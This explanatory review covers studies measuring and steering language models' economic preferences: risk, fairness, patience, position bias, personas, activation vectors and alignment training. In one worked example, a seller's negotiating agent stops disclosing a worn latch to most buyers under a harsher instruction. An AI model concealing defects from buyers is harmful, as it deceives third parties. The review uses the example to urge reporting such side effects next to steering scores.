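Before estimating any attitude to risk, Buchanan and Foster tested whether their twelve models meet six conditions from the economic theory of rational choice. Each test gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model meets the condition perfectly.

| Test | What the model faces | What it should do | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any menu | Answer only with a label on the menu | 0.758 to 1.000 |
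| Reflexivity | The same portfolio listed twice, as A and as B | Choose each label equally often | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | One portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the other | Favour the better one | 1.000 in every model |
| Transitivity | Three portfolios, compared two at a time | Avoid circular preferences | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | A portfolio that improves step by step, against a fixed one | Switch sides somewhere along the way | 1.000 in every model |
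| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Two portfolios, then the same two plus a third that is worse than both | Keep the same odds between the original two | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The perfect score on the monotonicity test is more impressive than the one on the continuity test. To pass the monotonicity test, a model only has to give the better portfolio more probability than the worse one, but the downloadable models favoured it by an average of 6.1 logits, which is odds of more than 400 to 1. The continuity test is easier because even a model whose preference switched abruptly from one option to the other would pass.

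The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but its table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. A score of 0.857 means that about one in seven of Haiku's chains of comparisons ended in a circle. Some of these circles may be due to chance, because the researchers inferred Haiku's preferences from 25 samples per menu, and two nearly tied portfolios can easily come out in the wrong order. However, GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 1.000 with the same number of samples.

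The models did worst on the two tests where nothing economically relevant changes. A reflexivity score is twice the share of choices that go to the less favoured of two identical portfolios. Llama 3.1 8B, the best model on this test, split its choices 58 to 42, while Qwen 3 14B chose the same copy 99.95% of the time. Most of the downloadable models favoured the first option, but Gemma 4 favoured the second. Sampling noise slightly lowers the scores of closed models. Even 20 tosses of a fair coin would score only about 0.82 on average, because they rarely split evenly. Noise can't explain the scores of 0.009 for GPT-4o and 0.000 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

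Swapping the order of the portfolios lets Buchanan and Foster correct for position. Suppose a model sees a safer portfolio as Option A and a riskier one as Option B, and A's logit is 2.0 higher than B's. After the swap, the riskier portfolio is Option A, and A's logit is still 0.8 higher. At a temperature of 1, the model would pick the safer portfolio 88% of the time in the first order and 31% of the time in the second. Half the difference between the two gaps, (2.0 − 0.8)/2 = 0.6, is the model's preference for the safer portfolio. Half their sum, 1.4, is the bonus for coming first, which is close to the average they found for Qwen 3 14B. Without this bonus, the model would pick the safer portfolio about 65% of the time.

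The corrected figure describes the model's preference without the position bonus, but a client gets choices that include the bonus, because an agent at work usually sees its options in only one order. An operator who wants the corrected behaviour has to run each close decision in both orders and treat a disagreement as a tie. A single fixed adjustment would not work, because the bonus depends on the menu. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option by 0.30 logits on the menus that Buchanan and Foster designed for their estimates, and the second option by 0.97 on menus drawn at random from the same grid.

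The paper's appendix contradicts its main text, which says that the models show a position bias only when the two portfolios are identical, where it costs nobody anything. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven downloadable models picked the same slot in both orders, which means that position decided the choice. This never happened when one portfolio was better in every respect, but it happened in 14% of cases when the model had to trade return against risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios were worth about the same to it.

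These figures also explain why changing the order of the options affects the strength of a model's preference but mostly leaves its ranking the same. On the trade-off menus, the corrected preference averaged 4.2 logits. A bonus of 1.4 raises that to 5.6 in one order and lowers it to 2.8 in the other, and the model picks the same portfolio at least 94% of the time in both. On the near-ties, the preference averaged only 1.8 logits, so the bonus could more easily outweigh it. A seller can ignore the problem when her agent is comparing $60 with $20, but not when it is comparing $60 with $50 and a helmet, particularly as the buyer writes the message and chooses which offer comes first.

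The buyer could also add a third offer of $40 and no helmet. This offer is worse than the other two, so it should not affect the choice between them. In the portfolio experiment, Gemma 4 scored 0.122 for independence, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15 when a useless third option is added. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2.

The reflexivity and independence scores both penalise decisiveness, so they don't by themselves show that Llama 3.1 8B is steadier than Gemma 4. A model that tossed a coin every time would score 1 on both, because its odds would always be even. Gemma 4 is the most decisive of the twelve models and Llama is the least. Dividing each shift in the log-odds by κ, the number of logits per percentage point of return for that model, roughly adjusts for this difference. After the adjustment, the useless option moves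 Gemma 4's comparison of the other two by about 1.8 points of return and Llama's by about 4.2. Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position also causes the failures of independence, since models that do badly on one test tend to do badly on the other. Differences in decisiveness could account for part of that pattern.

Some models' measured risk aversion depends heavily on how the prompt is worded and laid out. Buchanan and Foster gave the seven downloadable models the same menus in a compact layout, and again with neutral synonyms such as "select" for "choose". Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion, β, was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 with the synonyms and 0.00015 in the compact layout, where the model almost ignored risk. Ministral 3's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 in both alternatives. With the original wording, these two had looked like the most cautious of all twelve models.

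The difference in wording could change the advice a client gets. In the earlier example, the preference between the 6% and 12% portfolios switches at a β of about 0.0049. Ministral leaned towards the safer portfolio with the original wording and towards the riskier one with both of the others. Gemma 4's β varied much less, between 0.0044 and 0.0050, but it still switched from the riskier portfolio to the safer one with the synonyms. A ranking of models by caution based on a single prompt would therefore look far more certain than it is.

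The position bonus grew in the four smaller models that Buchanan and Foster let reason before answering. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits. Qwen 3 8B switched from favouring the first option by 0.30 logits to favouring the second by 1.14. Reasoning also made the models more decisive, which inflates every gap, but the bonus still grew in all four after dividing by κ to correct for this.

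All twelve models were available when the researchers ran the study in June 2026, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dated from the summer of 2024. None was built to reason at length before answering. The model listed in the paper as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite may have been a newer version, because the researchers accessed it through an identifier ending in "latest", and developers can redirect such identifiers to newer versions.

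The closest thing to a retest is a comparison of two Google models, Gemma 2 and the newer Gemma 4. An option's position decided 18% of trade-offs for Gemma 2 and only 4% for Gemma 4, but on near-ties the figure rose from 27% to 36%. Gemma 4 is also more than three times as large, so these differences may not be due to its being newer.

### Playing the game and giving advice

Cook and colleagues changed the model's role in the dictator game but kept the payoffs the same. In one version, the model helps Player A decide what to offer. In another, they tell the model that it is Player A. In the third, the model divides a pot with the user, who asks what share it will "offer to me". The table gives the estimated offers, as a share of the pot, when the model isn't asked for a reason.

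| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Dividing a pot with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout give away more than 40% when they play as Player A, but they advise Player A to keep almost everything. A tester who only saw them play would conclude that both models are generous and wrongly expect their advice to be generous too.

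The prompts differ in more than the role, though, because only the adviser's prompt includes a reminder that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible. The models may have made low offers because they were following that stated goal, and the role may have had little effect. Cook and colleagues could have separated the two effects by putting the reminder in every prompt, or in none.

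If the reminder is responsible, the bike seller could get the same effect by stating her goal in one sentence. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 would then look worse, because they recommended giving away half of Player A's money despite having the same reminder in their prompts. A representative that regularly did this would be failing its principal on a point the instruction had settled.

The reminder can't explain the gap between the two playing roles, because neither of those prompts contains it. Mistral Small 3.1 offers 44% to an abstract Player B and 16% to the user. A model with a habit of pleasing its users should offer the user more than Player B. The two prompts describe the same decision, so the difference of 28 percentage points is hard to justify.

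The models tested were downloadable ones from 2024 and 2025. Cook and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude because outsiders cannot run them independently, so the study did not directly test the role effect on the products that most companies would deploy.

### The same payoffs in a different story

In another set of prompts, Cook and colleagues kept the payoffs of the dictator game but changed the scenario, a technique they call prompt masking. In one version, the user has come home from Japan with yen that an exchange counter would buy for, say, $500. The user can offer the yen to an acquaintance at a discount of p. If the acquaintance accepts, he pays (1 − p) × $500; if he refuses, the user gets the full $500 at the counter. With an accepted discount of 20%, the user ends up with $400 and the acquaintance gains $100, the same split as if the user had offered him a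 fifth of $500 in the dictator game.

In other versions, a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent, or a currency trader can sell a position to an institution below the market price. As in the dictator game, the landlord or trader always earns the most money by giving nothing away.

| Model | Dictator game | Yen sold to an acquaintance | Landlord's rent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 39% | 22% |
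| Phi 4 | 52% | 53% | 16% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 13% | 26% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 13% |

All three columns come from requests for advice. Only the dictator game includes the reminder to maximise points, which should, if anything, have lowered the offers in that column. Most of the models still give away less in the yen version than in the dictator game, and both Llama 4 models drop to zero in the yen and currency-trader versions. OLMo 2's discount on the yen falls further, to about 17%, when the prompt includes a request for a reason.

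But the stories don't affect every model the same way. Phi 4 still recommends a discount of about half on the yen. Gemma 3, which gives nothing in the original game, recommends taking 13% off the rent. Cook and colleagues also found these stories through "substantial trial and error", so the size of the effect partly reflects a search for stories that work, and an arbitrary change of setting might change the recommendations less.

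There are good reasons to think the shift is sensible. A pot that two people must divide seems like a windfall to which both have some claim, whereas the yen belong to the traveller. An institution that buys currency has no claim on the trader's generosity, and a trader who gave away half of a $201,000 position would probably lose his job. People also share less with those who are socially distant, and Cook and colleagues wrote the stories to create that distance. On this view, the models have a steady preference that depends on the relationship between the parties, and the dictator game describes only one relationship.

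One detail of the yen experiment counts against this explanation. The buyer is the user's best friend in half of the prompts and an acquaintance in the other half. If the models were responding to the relationship, the friend should get a better price. In the five models with published estimates, the difference was at most about two percentage points, and some of them offered the friend slightly less. The models may therefore have responded more to the vocabulary of exchange rates and discounts than to the social situation.

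*Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) tested GPT-4o and ten open 2024 models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3 families in a dictator game. The prompt described the recipient as a friend, a stranger the player would meet afterwards, or a stranger the player would never meet. Most of the models responded as one would expect from studies of people. So models can take account of a relationship when a dictator game describes it plainly, even though the best friend in the yen experiment got no discount.

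Ma also checked whether the model had understood the payoffs, as every reframing experiment should. Each answer had to include the final sums for both players. The share with correct arithmetic ranged from 5% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 96% for Llama 3.1 70B, and Ma discarded the rest. Without this check, a tester could mistake a calculation error for a change in preference, particularly when the new story makes the arithmetic harder, as a discount on yen does.

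Most of the models in Ma's study gave either nothing or half, with little in between. An average offer of 25% may therefore come from a model that never offers a quarter and splits its answers evenly between nothing and half. If a new description switches some of those answers from one to the other, the average will move a long way, so the individual answers are worth checking before one concludes that a model has become "a bit less generous".

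A tester can check whether an agent is responding to the situation or only to the words by keeping one story and changing one fact at a time. In a bike sale, the tester could make the buyer a friend of the seller, then separately quote the same price in euros. The seller may want the agent to consider the friendship, but won't want the currency to matter. An agent that responds only to the first change has a preference the seller can use, even if it behaves quite differently in a dictator game.

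### Waiting for a better offer

The dictator game involves one decision, but selling a bike may involve several, and a seller who refuses an offer risks not getting a better one. Cook and colleagues studied this kind of problem with a job-search task, in which an unemployed worker can accept a daily wage permanently or wait for a better offer. She receives a benefit b each day while she waits. She also has some chance of dying each day, which would end the payments. The model is given these figures and asked whether she should take the current offer.

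Her best strategy is to set a reservation wage, the lowest wage worth accepting, and to refuse everything below it. At this wage, r, accepting and waiting are worth the same to her, which gives

r = b + δ/(1 − δ) × E[max(w − r, 0)]

Here w is the next offer and δ is her discount factor, the weight she puts on tomorrow's income relative to today's after allowing for the risk of dying. The last term is the average amount by which a new offer exceeds r, with offers below r counting as zero. Suppose the benefit is $100 and wage offers follow a normal distribution with an average of $200 and a standard deviation of $50. A worker who accepts any offer of at least $150 has a δ of 0.48. Her δ is 0.83 if she holds out for $200 and 0.97 if she holds out for $250. A researcher can therefore work out how patient a model is from the lowest offer it accepts.

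Cook and colleagues showed each model a range of offers and looked for that switching point. The models made mistakes both below and above it, so the researchers fitted a step with an error rate on each side. They counted the result as a reservation wage only if the step described the answers better than a constant acceptance rate, acceptance rose at the step, and the model was right more often than wrong on each side. Mistral v0.3 usually failed these tests because it accepted almost every offer. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a permanent wage below the benefit, which no degree of impatience can justify.

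Where the answers did fit the theory, most models had an average discount factor between 0.2 and 0.8, which is extremely impatient. In a task with daily payments, a factor of 0.8 makes income a week away worth about a fifth of income today, and a factor of 0.2 makes it worth almost nothing. Within a single model and task version, the estimates typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. The true inconsistency is larger, because these figures exclude every run in which the model had no usable reservation wage.

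If the discount factor measured a real preference, it would stay the same when the benefit or the average wage changed, but for several models it shifted. Phi 4 seemed less patient when the benefit was higher and more patient when the average wage was higher. A model that simply accepts any offer above the average wage could produce both effects. In the example, its threshold is $200 whatever the benefit, so raising the benefit from $100 to $150 lowers the inferred δ from 0.83 to 0.71 even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Phi 4's thresholds did follow the average wage much more closely than the benefit, so some of its apparent impatience may result from applying the formula to a rule of thumb.

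The story affected estimated patience here too, and the direction again varied by model. Compared with the version about selling a financial asset, the job-search version raised Gemma 3's estimated patience by 0.24, lowered OLMo 2's by 0.52 and left Phi 4 Reasoning Plus's unchanged. Phi 4 itself was also less patient in the job-search version, but familiarity with the published job-search problem looks like a doubtful explanation. Its patience fell almost as much, by 0.34, in a third version about selling a good in a market, which doesn't mention jobs or wages.

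The two reasoning versions of Phi 4, which Microsoft trained further to work through problems step by step, did worse than the ordinary one. The researchers' tables contain 1,029 reservation wages for Phi 4, 758 for Phi 4 Reasoning and 618 for Reasoning Plus. The researchers could match 700, 324 and 273 of these, respectively, to a discount factor. All three models are fairly small and emphasize mathematics and logic, so the result is a poor guide to large reasoning models, which the study did not test. Larger models generally did better, and Gemma 3, the largest in this task, had a usable reservation wage nearly every time.

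For the bike seller, an agent's response to a single offer is thus weak evidence of how long it will hold out. She would learn more from a trial sale with several offers and a deadline. The tester would vary how soon she needs the money and check whether the lowest price the agent will accept changes accordingly.

### Long conversations

Even in the job-search task, each prompt contains a single offer and no record of the offers the model has already refused. Buchanan and Foster likewise put every menu in a separate session so that earlier questions could not influence later ones. This makes the measurements cleaner, but it means neither study measured drift, the gradual change of a preference over a long conversation or stretch of work. By the time an agent in a negotiation considers a buyer's final offer, its context may contain dozens of messages, many of them pleas for a lower price.

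Two studies give some indirect reason to expect that a long conversation would affect a model's preferences. When Buchanan and Foster let models write out their reasoning, even a short passage of it changed the models' risk aversion and increased their position bonus. Trhlik and colleagues found that the surrounding task changes the rate at which a model trades one outcome for another. Neither result shows whether such changes would build up or fade over a hundred messages.

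A tester can measure drift by giving a seller's agent the same choice between two closely matched options at the start of a conversation, after twenty messages and after a hundred. The tester needs two conversation histories of equal length, one of ordinary haggling with a buyer and one of unrelated text. If the agent's choice changes after both, the length of the conversation is probably the cause. If it changes only after the haggling, the buyer has persuaded the agent, and the seller has to decide whether the buyer's messages gave it a good enough reason to change.

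## Steering with instructions, personas and internal vectors

Suppose a seller's agent meets every buyer halfway, and the seller wants it to bargain harder. The easiest fix is to add a sentence stating her objective. She could also write a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, or describe the sale as a different situation. Describing the situation differently worked on many models in the yen experiment but took a lot of trial and error. These methods require access only to the prompt. Activation steering, the most invasive method short of retraining, adds numbers to the model's internal state as it runs, so it requires a copy of the model itself.

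### Scoring a change

To compare these methods, a tester needs a measure of steerability. A simple one divides the shift achieved by the shift requested:

steerability = (new choice − old choice) ÷ (target − old choice)

A score of 1 means the model reached the target, and 0 means it didn't move. A score above 1 means it overshot, and a negative score means it moved in the wrong direction, as GPT-4 did when Ross and colleagues tried to change its attitude to losses.

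Suppose the seller's agent normally gives up 50% of the gap between her asking price and the buyer's offer, and she wants it to give up 20%. With one instruction it gives up 35%, which scores (35 − 50)/(20 − 50) = 0.5. With a harsher instruction it gives up 26%, which scores 0.8. Suppose also that the agent originally told 90% of buyers about the worn latch, and that this falls to 88% with the first instruction and 45% with the second. A seller who doesn't want to deceive anyone should then prefer the first instruction, despite its lower score. The tester should report such side effects next to the score, because a combined number wouldn't show how much honesty the seller gave up for the extra toughness.

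The ratio is unreliable when the old choice is already close to the target. If the agent gives up 22% and the seller wants 20%, a random change of four percentage points produces a score of 2 or −2, depending on its direction. The results should therefore also include the raw shift and how much the choice varies between identical runs.

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measures conditional steerability, which is how well a tester can guide a model towards one value when it conflicts with another. The paper collects 345 long dilemmas with serious consequences, such as which patient should receive a kidney. Its test is more demanding than those in most earlier work, which steered models towards a single value without a competing one. An agent that becomes more honest when honesty has no drawback may not do so when honesty costs the seller $20.

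The models were harder to steer towards values they already preferred, but the correlation was weak (−0.243), accounting for about 6% of the variation in steerability. Part of such a pattern can result from how a tester scores the shift. For example, an agent might put honesty ahead of price in 80 out of 100 sales where the two conflict. If the seller tells it to put honesty first, it does so in 90 sales. If she tells it to put price first, it does so in 60 sales, up from 20. The raw shifts are 10 and 40 sales, which make the agent look four times as steerable towards price. But it could gain at most 20 sales towards honesty and 80 towards price, so it covered half the available distance both times.

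### Stating the objective

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to divide $100 with another player. The prompts differed only in whether they called the model "a decision maker", "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". The researchers took the ten most probable next tokens, kept the valid amounts and calculated the average gift from their probabilities instead of sampling answers.

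Llama 3.1 8B gave 46.4% with the neutral prompt and 22.1% with the selfish one. A purely selfish player would give nothing, so the selfish prompt lowered the gift by 24.3 of a possible 46.4 points, for a steerability score of about 0.52. The word "generous" raised the gift by 2.7 points, to 49.1%. Scoring this shift requires deciding how much a generous person would give. The model's target appears to be about half, but a user who writes "be generous" might want it to give more.

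Lu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o explicit objectives, telling it to be either selfish or Kantian, which roughly means acting as one would want everyone to act. The instructions moved its average choices only modestly, and the choices remained insensitive to the payoffs. The insensitivity is the more serious problem. Suppose an agent told to care only about money starts rejecting 70% of offers instead of 50%. Its average has moved the right way, but if it rejects $20 and $58 equally often, it is no better at pursuing money. A tester can catch this by varying the payoffs after giving the instruction and checking that the choices follow them.

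A stated goal may also have no visible effect, as when OLMo 2 and Phi 4 advised Player A to give away half the pot despite the reminder about points.

Instructions that set a priority may be easier for a model to interpret than instructions that ask for a balance. Lee and colleagues also described a character's values to models and asked whether the character would find an action acceptable. The models could answer yes, no or ambiguous. When the character cared about both sides of the dilemma but put one first, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the right answer 95% of the time. When the character cared about both equally, it correctly answered "ambiguous" only 24% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 95% to 51%, and DeepSeek 3.1's from 97% to 12%. DeepSeek 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B often hedged in their written reasoning but then gave a definite verdict.

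These 2025 models were interpreting a character's values rather than acting for a principal. Still, a seller who writes "price and speed matter equally to me" should check that her agent hasn't picked just one of them. Lee and colleagues found that models were generally easier to steer when the question cast them as a third party, although some values, such as safety, gained more from first-person wording.

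### Describing a person instead

A persona prompt usually describes someone without stating their preferences, so the model has to infer how that person would choose. Cook and colleagues took 60 personas from a dataset of fictional Americans released by NVIDIA. Each combines attributes such as age, education and occupation, drawn from population statistics, with a short biography written by a language model. One is a 54-year-old secretary in Dallas, Georgia, who mentors younger colleagues and has an "occasional competitive streak".

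The researchers varied the wording of the instruction to adopt the persona and whether the description appeared in the user's message or in the system message, which an operator normally writes. They collected about 25,000 dictator-game answers from each of seven models, then calculated how much of the variation in the answers they could explain by the persona and its place in the prompt. They ran a similar test on the job-search task. A dash in the table means the paper gives no figure.

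| Model | Variation explained, dictator game | Variation explained, job search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 64.8% | 1.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Phi 4 | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 2.5% | – |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | – | 6.2% |

The paper's text gives 69% for Gemma 3 in the dictator game, while its table gives 65%. The personas account for only part of either figure. Moving the same description between the system message and the user's message changed Gemma 3's average offer by 18.5 percentage points, and the other models' by three points or less. An operator who tests a persona in one place and deploys it in the other could get quite different behaviour.

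Gemma 3 was more likely to make selfish offers when its persona had studied business, education or a scientific or technical subject. No one had asked it to link these subjects with selfishness, so this shows that Gemma 3 responds to personas, but not that an operator could use one to reach a chosen level of generosity. But in the job-search task, Gemma 3 responded to personas as little as the other models did.

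The other models' low figures may be reasonable, because the secretary's biography doesn't indicate how she would divide $510 with a stranger, and a model may be right to ignore her occupation when making an offer. The calculation also compares personas only with one another, so it misses any effect they all share. If every persona raised a model's offers from 20% to 45%, the persona would explain none of the variation, even though adding one had more than doubled the offers.

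Cook and colleagues report that models given a persona generally kept their preference for near-equal splits but changed how they justified it. Playing an accountant called Kathleen, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45% and wrote, "As an experienced accountant, I value fairness and balance." But when asked to divide a pot with the user and give its reasons, as in the paper's sample prompt, Mistral Small 3.1 offers only about 22% without a persona, so having a persona may have raised the offer to 45%. Either way, the accountant's vocabulary is a poor guide to the choice. A seller who tells her agent to be a hard-nosed dealer should look at the prices it gets, since it could talk like a dealer and still split the difference.

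Ma varied personas more systematically in the dictator-game study that compared GPT-4o with ten open models. Each persona combined nine demographic attributes, such as education and household income, with one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. A higher household income made the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models more generous and the Phi 3 and Qwen 2.5 models less so. Ma also checked whether 14 factors, including some features of the game itself, changed the models' giving in the direction expected from studies of people. Ten factors did so in the largest Llama model, but only two did in GPT-4o. When Ma asked the models to predict what such a person would do, rather than to act as that person, the number for GPT-4o rose only to four.

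Ma suggests that GPT-4o may ignore these attributes because its developers tried to remove stereotypes. That is probably good for the people it deals with, but it also means a demographic persona won't steer it. Where such a persona does work, it relies on an association between a group and a behaviour, whereas the word "selfish" names the behaviour the operator wants. The association can also reverse when the operator changes model.

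### Adding a vector to the internal state

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which receives a list of numbers for every token, changes it and passes it on. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Activation steering changes these lists directly, so the operator doesn't have to find words that work on every new task, though someone still has to choose the words that define the direction of the change.

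Cook and colleagues began with pairs of prompts based on their currency-trader version of the dictator game. The prompts in each pair were identical except that one described the model as "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other as "a fair and equitable agent". The researchers ran the model on both, recorded its internal states and subtracted the fair prompt's state from the rational prompt's. Everything the two prompts share, such as the currency and the sum of money, should largely cancel out. The result is a control vector that points from "fair" towards "rational". They used many pairs with synonyms so that the vector would not depend on one phrase.

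The researchers steered the model on a new prompt by multiplying the vector Δ by a chosen strength s and adding the result to the internal state g, so that the next layer received g + sΔ instead of g. A positive s pushes the model towards "rational", and a negative s towards "fair".

Suppose a state has only three numbers. The rational prompt gives (2.0, 0.5, 1.1) and the fair prompt gives (1.2, 1.5, 1.1). Subtracting the second state from the first gives the vector (0.8, −1.0, 0). If a new prompt produces the state (1.5, 1.0, 0.3), steering at strength 0.5 adds half the vector, which changes the state to (1.9, 0.5, 0.3). The third number stays the same because it was the same for both original prompts.

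The vector also worked in the plain dictator game, although every pair described the currency trade. Cook and colleagues show results for Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. Higher strengths tended to move offers towards nothing, and negative strengths moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3, which normally offers nothing, made equal offers at an extreme strength. The vector must therefore have captured more than the vocabulary of currency trading, but the two games have the same payoffs, so it did not have to generalise very far.

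The vector's strength can be adjusted gradually, which a persona does not allow. But changing it shifts the distribution of answers without fixing any single one, and the tester has to find by experiment which setting produces, say, an average offer of 30% in a given model. The vector may also capture more than the operator intended. A fair person can also be rational, and "rationally optimizing" is the language of economics textbooks, so the vector may partly make a model behave like an economics student. An operator who only wants less generosity could build the pairs from "selfish" and "generous" instead.

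The results were much less consistent in the job-search task. The worker in this task might die before a better offer arrives, so a model could treat waiting as a matter of patience or of risk. Cook and colleagues did not know which concept a model would apply, so they built a vector for each. Neither worked clearly better. The risk vector moved Phi 4's estimated discount factor across a wide range, but only up to about 0.85, which still makes income a week away worth about a third of income today. Gemma 3 did not respond at any strength.

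They suggest that some preferences may be spread too diffusely through a model for a single vector to capture. The measure may also be partly responsible, because some of Phi 4's apparent impatience may come from a rule of thumb about wages. A patience vector would have little to change if the model isn't weighing the future at all.

### When a vector seems to work

Ma (2025), in *Steering Prosocial AI Agents*, tried to strengthen or weaken the influence of one persona attribute, sex, on whether Llama 3.1 8B gave anything. Ma averaged the model's internal states over many games with female personas and over many with male personas, then subtracted one average from the other. Ma removed any overlap between the resulting vector and the vectors for age, the wording of the game and whether the players would meet afterwards. Ma then kept only the part of the vector that pointed from giving nothing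 towards giving half, and added it at 61 strengths in each of 31 layers, with 1,000 games for each of the 1,891 combinations.

Female personas were significantly more or less likely to give than male ones in 320 of the combinations (17%). They were more likely to give in 315 of these, even when the intervention's strength was negative and should have had the opposite effect. Strength had almost no correlation with the outcome. Ma acknowledges that there is no clear pattern but still concludes that the interventions can substantially alter the model's decisions.

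The results fit the simpler explanation that the vector did very little. Before any steering, female personas were already slightly more likely to give (estimated effect 0.21, standard error about 0.19). If 0.21 is the true effect, repeating the unsteered experiment would produce a significant positive result about a fifth of the time. The formula in the paper also adds the same vector regardless of the persona's sex, which should affect overall giving more than the gap between male and female personas.

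Ma also ran a useful check for side effects, measuring whether each intervention changed the influence of the other factors. In 284 of the 320 cases it did not. This would be more reassuring if the interventions had clearly had their intended effect, because a vector that does nothing has no side effects either. Operators can compensate only up to a point by increasing the strength. Ma cites earlier work suggesting that a model may produce nonsense at strengths above about 15, although strengths are hard to compare between studies because each study scales its vectors differently.

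### Finding the features behind giving

Zhang and colleagues got much clearer effects with the same small Llama model. They took the difference between the model's internal states under the generous and selfish prompts and broke it down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They repeated the comparison with eight variations of the prompts, including other sums of money and words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that differed in the same direction every time, and selected the 2,048 most strongly associated with the contrast, about 0.024% of the total. Some of these features make tokens such as "zero" and "minimal" more likely, and others do the same for "split" and "equal".

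A feature may accompany generosity without causing it. To test for causation, the researchers ran the generous prompt but replaced the values of chosen features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. When they did this to 328 features that are relatively active in multi-step reasoning tasks, the average gift fell by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Replacing the values of 327 features associated with quicker judgments, such as whether a film review is positive, lowered the average gift by 1.0 point, and doing the same to a random selection of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6.

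The researchers then combined the 655 features from the first two groups into a steering vector and added it under the neutral prompt. They tested it on games that they had not used to build it. In a trust game where the invested money triples before reaching the recipient, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. It invested 43.2% with the vector at a strength of 1 and 2.8% at −1. The vector also raised contributions to a shared fund and offers in the ultimatum game. It hardly changed the answers to three trick arithmetic questions, such as the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more.

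This is better evidence of transfer than the move from currency trading to the dictator game, because the new games have different payoffs. It is less certain what transferred. In the ultimatum game, applying the same vector to the responder raised the lowest offer the model would accept. A generous player would accept less, so the vector seems to encode a preference for equal shares more than generosity. If a seller increased the vector's strength, her agent might offer buyers more but also reject more low bids.

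Steering may also change which numbers the model names without changing its preference for sharing. In all of these games, the model answers with a number, and the more generous or fairer answer is also the larger one. Some of the features directly promote tokens such as "50" and "split". The arithmetic questions make a general push towards larger numbers unlikely, but the model could still be tending to name something closer to half of the available sum. A tester could check this by asking how much the model wants to keep, since a real preference for sharing should then produce smaller numbers.

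All of the vector experiments used models that anyone can download, and Zhang and colleagues also needed a ready-made autoencoder for their model. A company that uses a closed model through an API normally can't add a vector, although the model's developer could. In a negotiation, a vector has one likely advantage over a prompt, because a buyer can write "be generous" in a message but can't add numbers to the agent's internal state. The buyer's arguments still affect that state, and the experiments don't show whether a vector would outweigh them over a hundred messages, because each prompt asked for only one decision.

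## Changing preferences by training

Unlike instructions, personas and vectors, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The new preference should therefore last without being repeated in the prompt. Developers have already fine-tuned the models that customers use, to turn a program that continues text into an assistant. That earlier training probably produced some of the default preferences that principals now want to change.

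### Where defaults come from

A developer first trains a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then trains it further on example answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. Researchers call the result an aligned model. If the judges prefer fair and conciliatory replies, this second stage should make such replies more common.

One common method rewards the model for answers that people approve of and penalises it for moving away from the base model. In theory, the best compromise between the two is

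P_aligned(x) ∝ P_base(x) × exp(r(x)/b)

where r(x) is the reward for answer x, b is the strength of the penalty, and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a base model playing a seller holds out for its price 60% of the time and splits the difference 40% of the time. If splitting earns one more unit of reward and b is 0.5, the odds of splitting rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. The aligned model then splits the difference 83% of the time. It can still hold out, but a mild taste among the judges has become a strong default.

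Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared base and aligned models as predictors of human behaviour. They used 120 pairs of downloadable models, each pair being a base model and its aligned version from the same developer. They showed each model the record of a game up to a human player's decision and recorded the probability it gave to every possible decision. The data covered 10,050 decisions in four kinds of multi-round game. In the persuasion game, a buyer decided 20 times whether to trust a seller's claims about quality.

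The researchers then checked which model's probabilities correlated better with what people did. They dropped pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid decisions, or in which both predicted poorly. The table counts the remaining pairs and includes two further datasets without repeated play.

| Setting | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
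|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a shrinking sum | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-player games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

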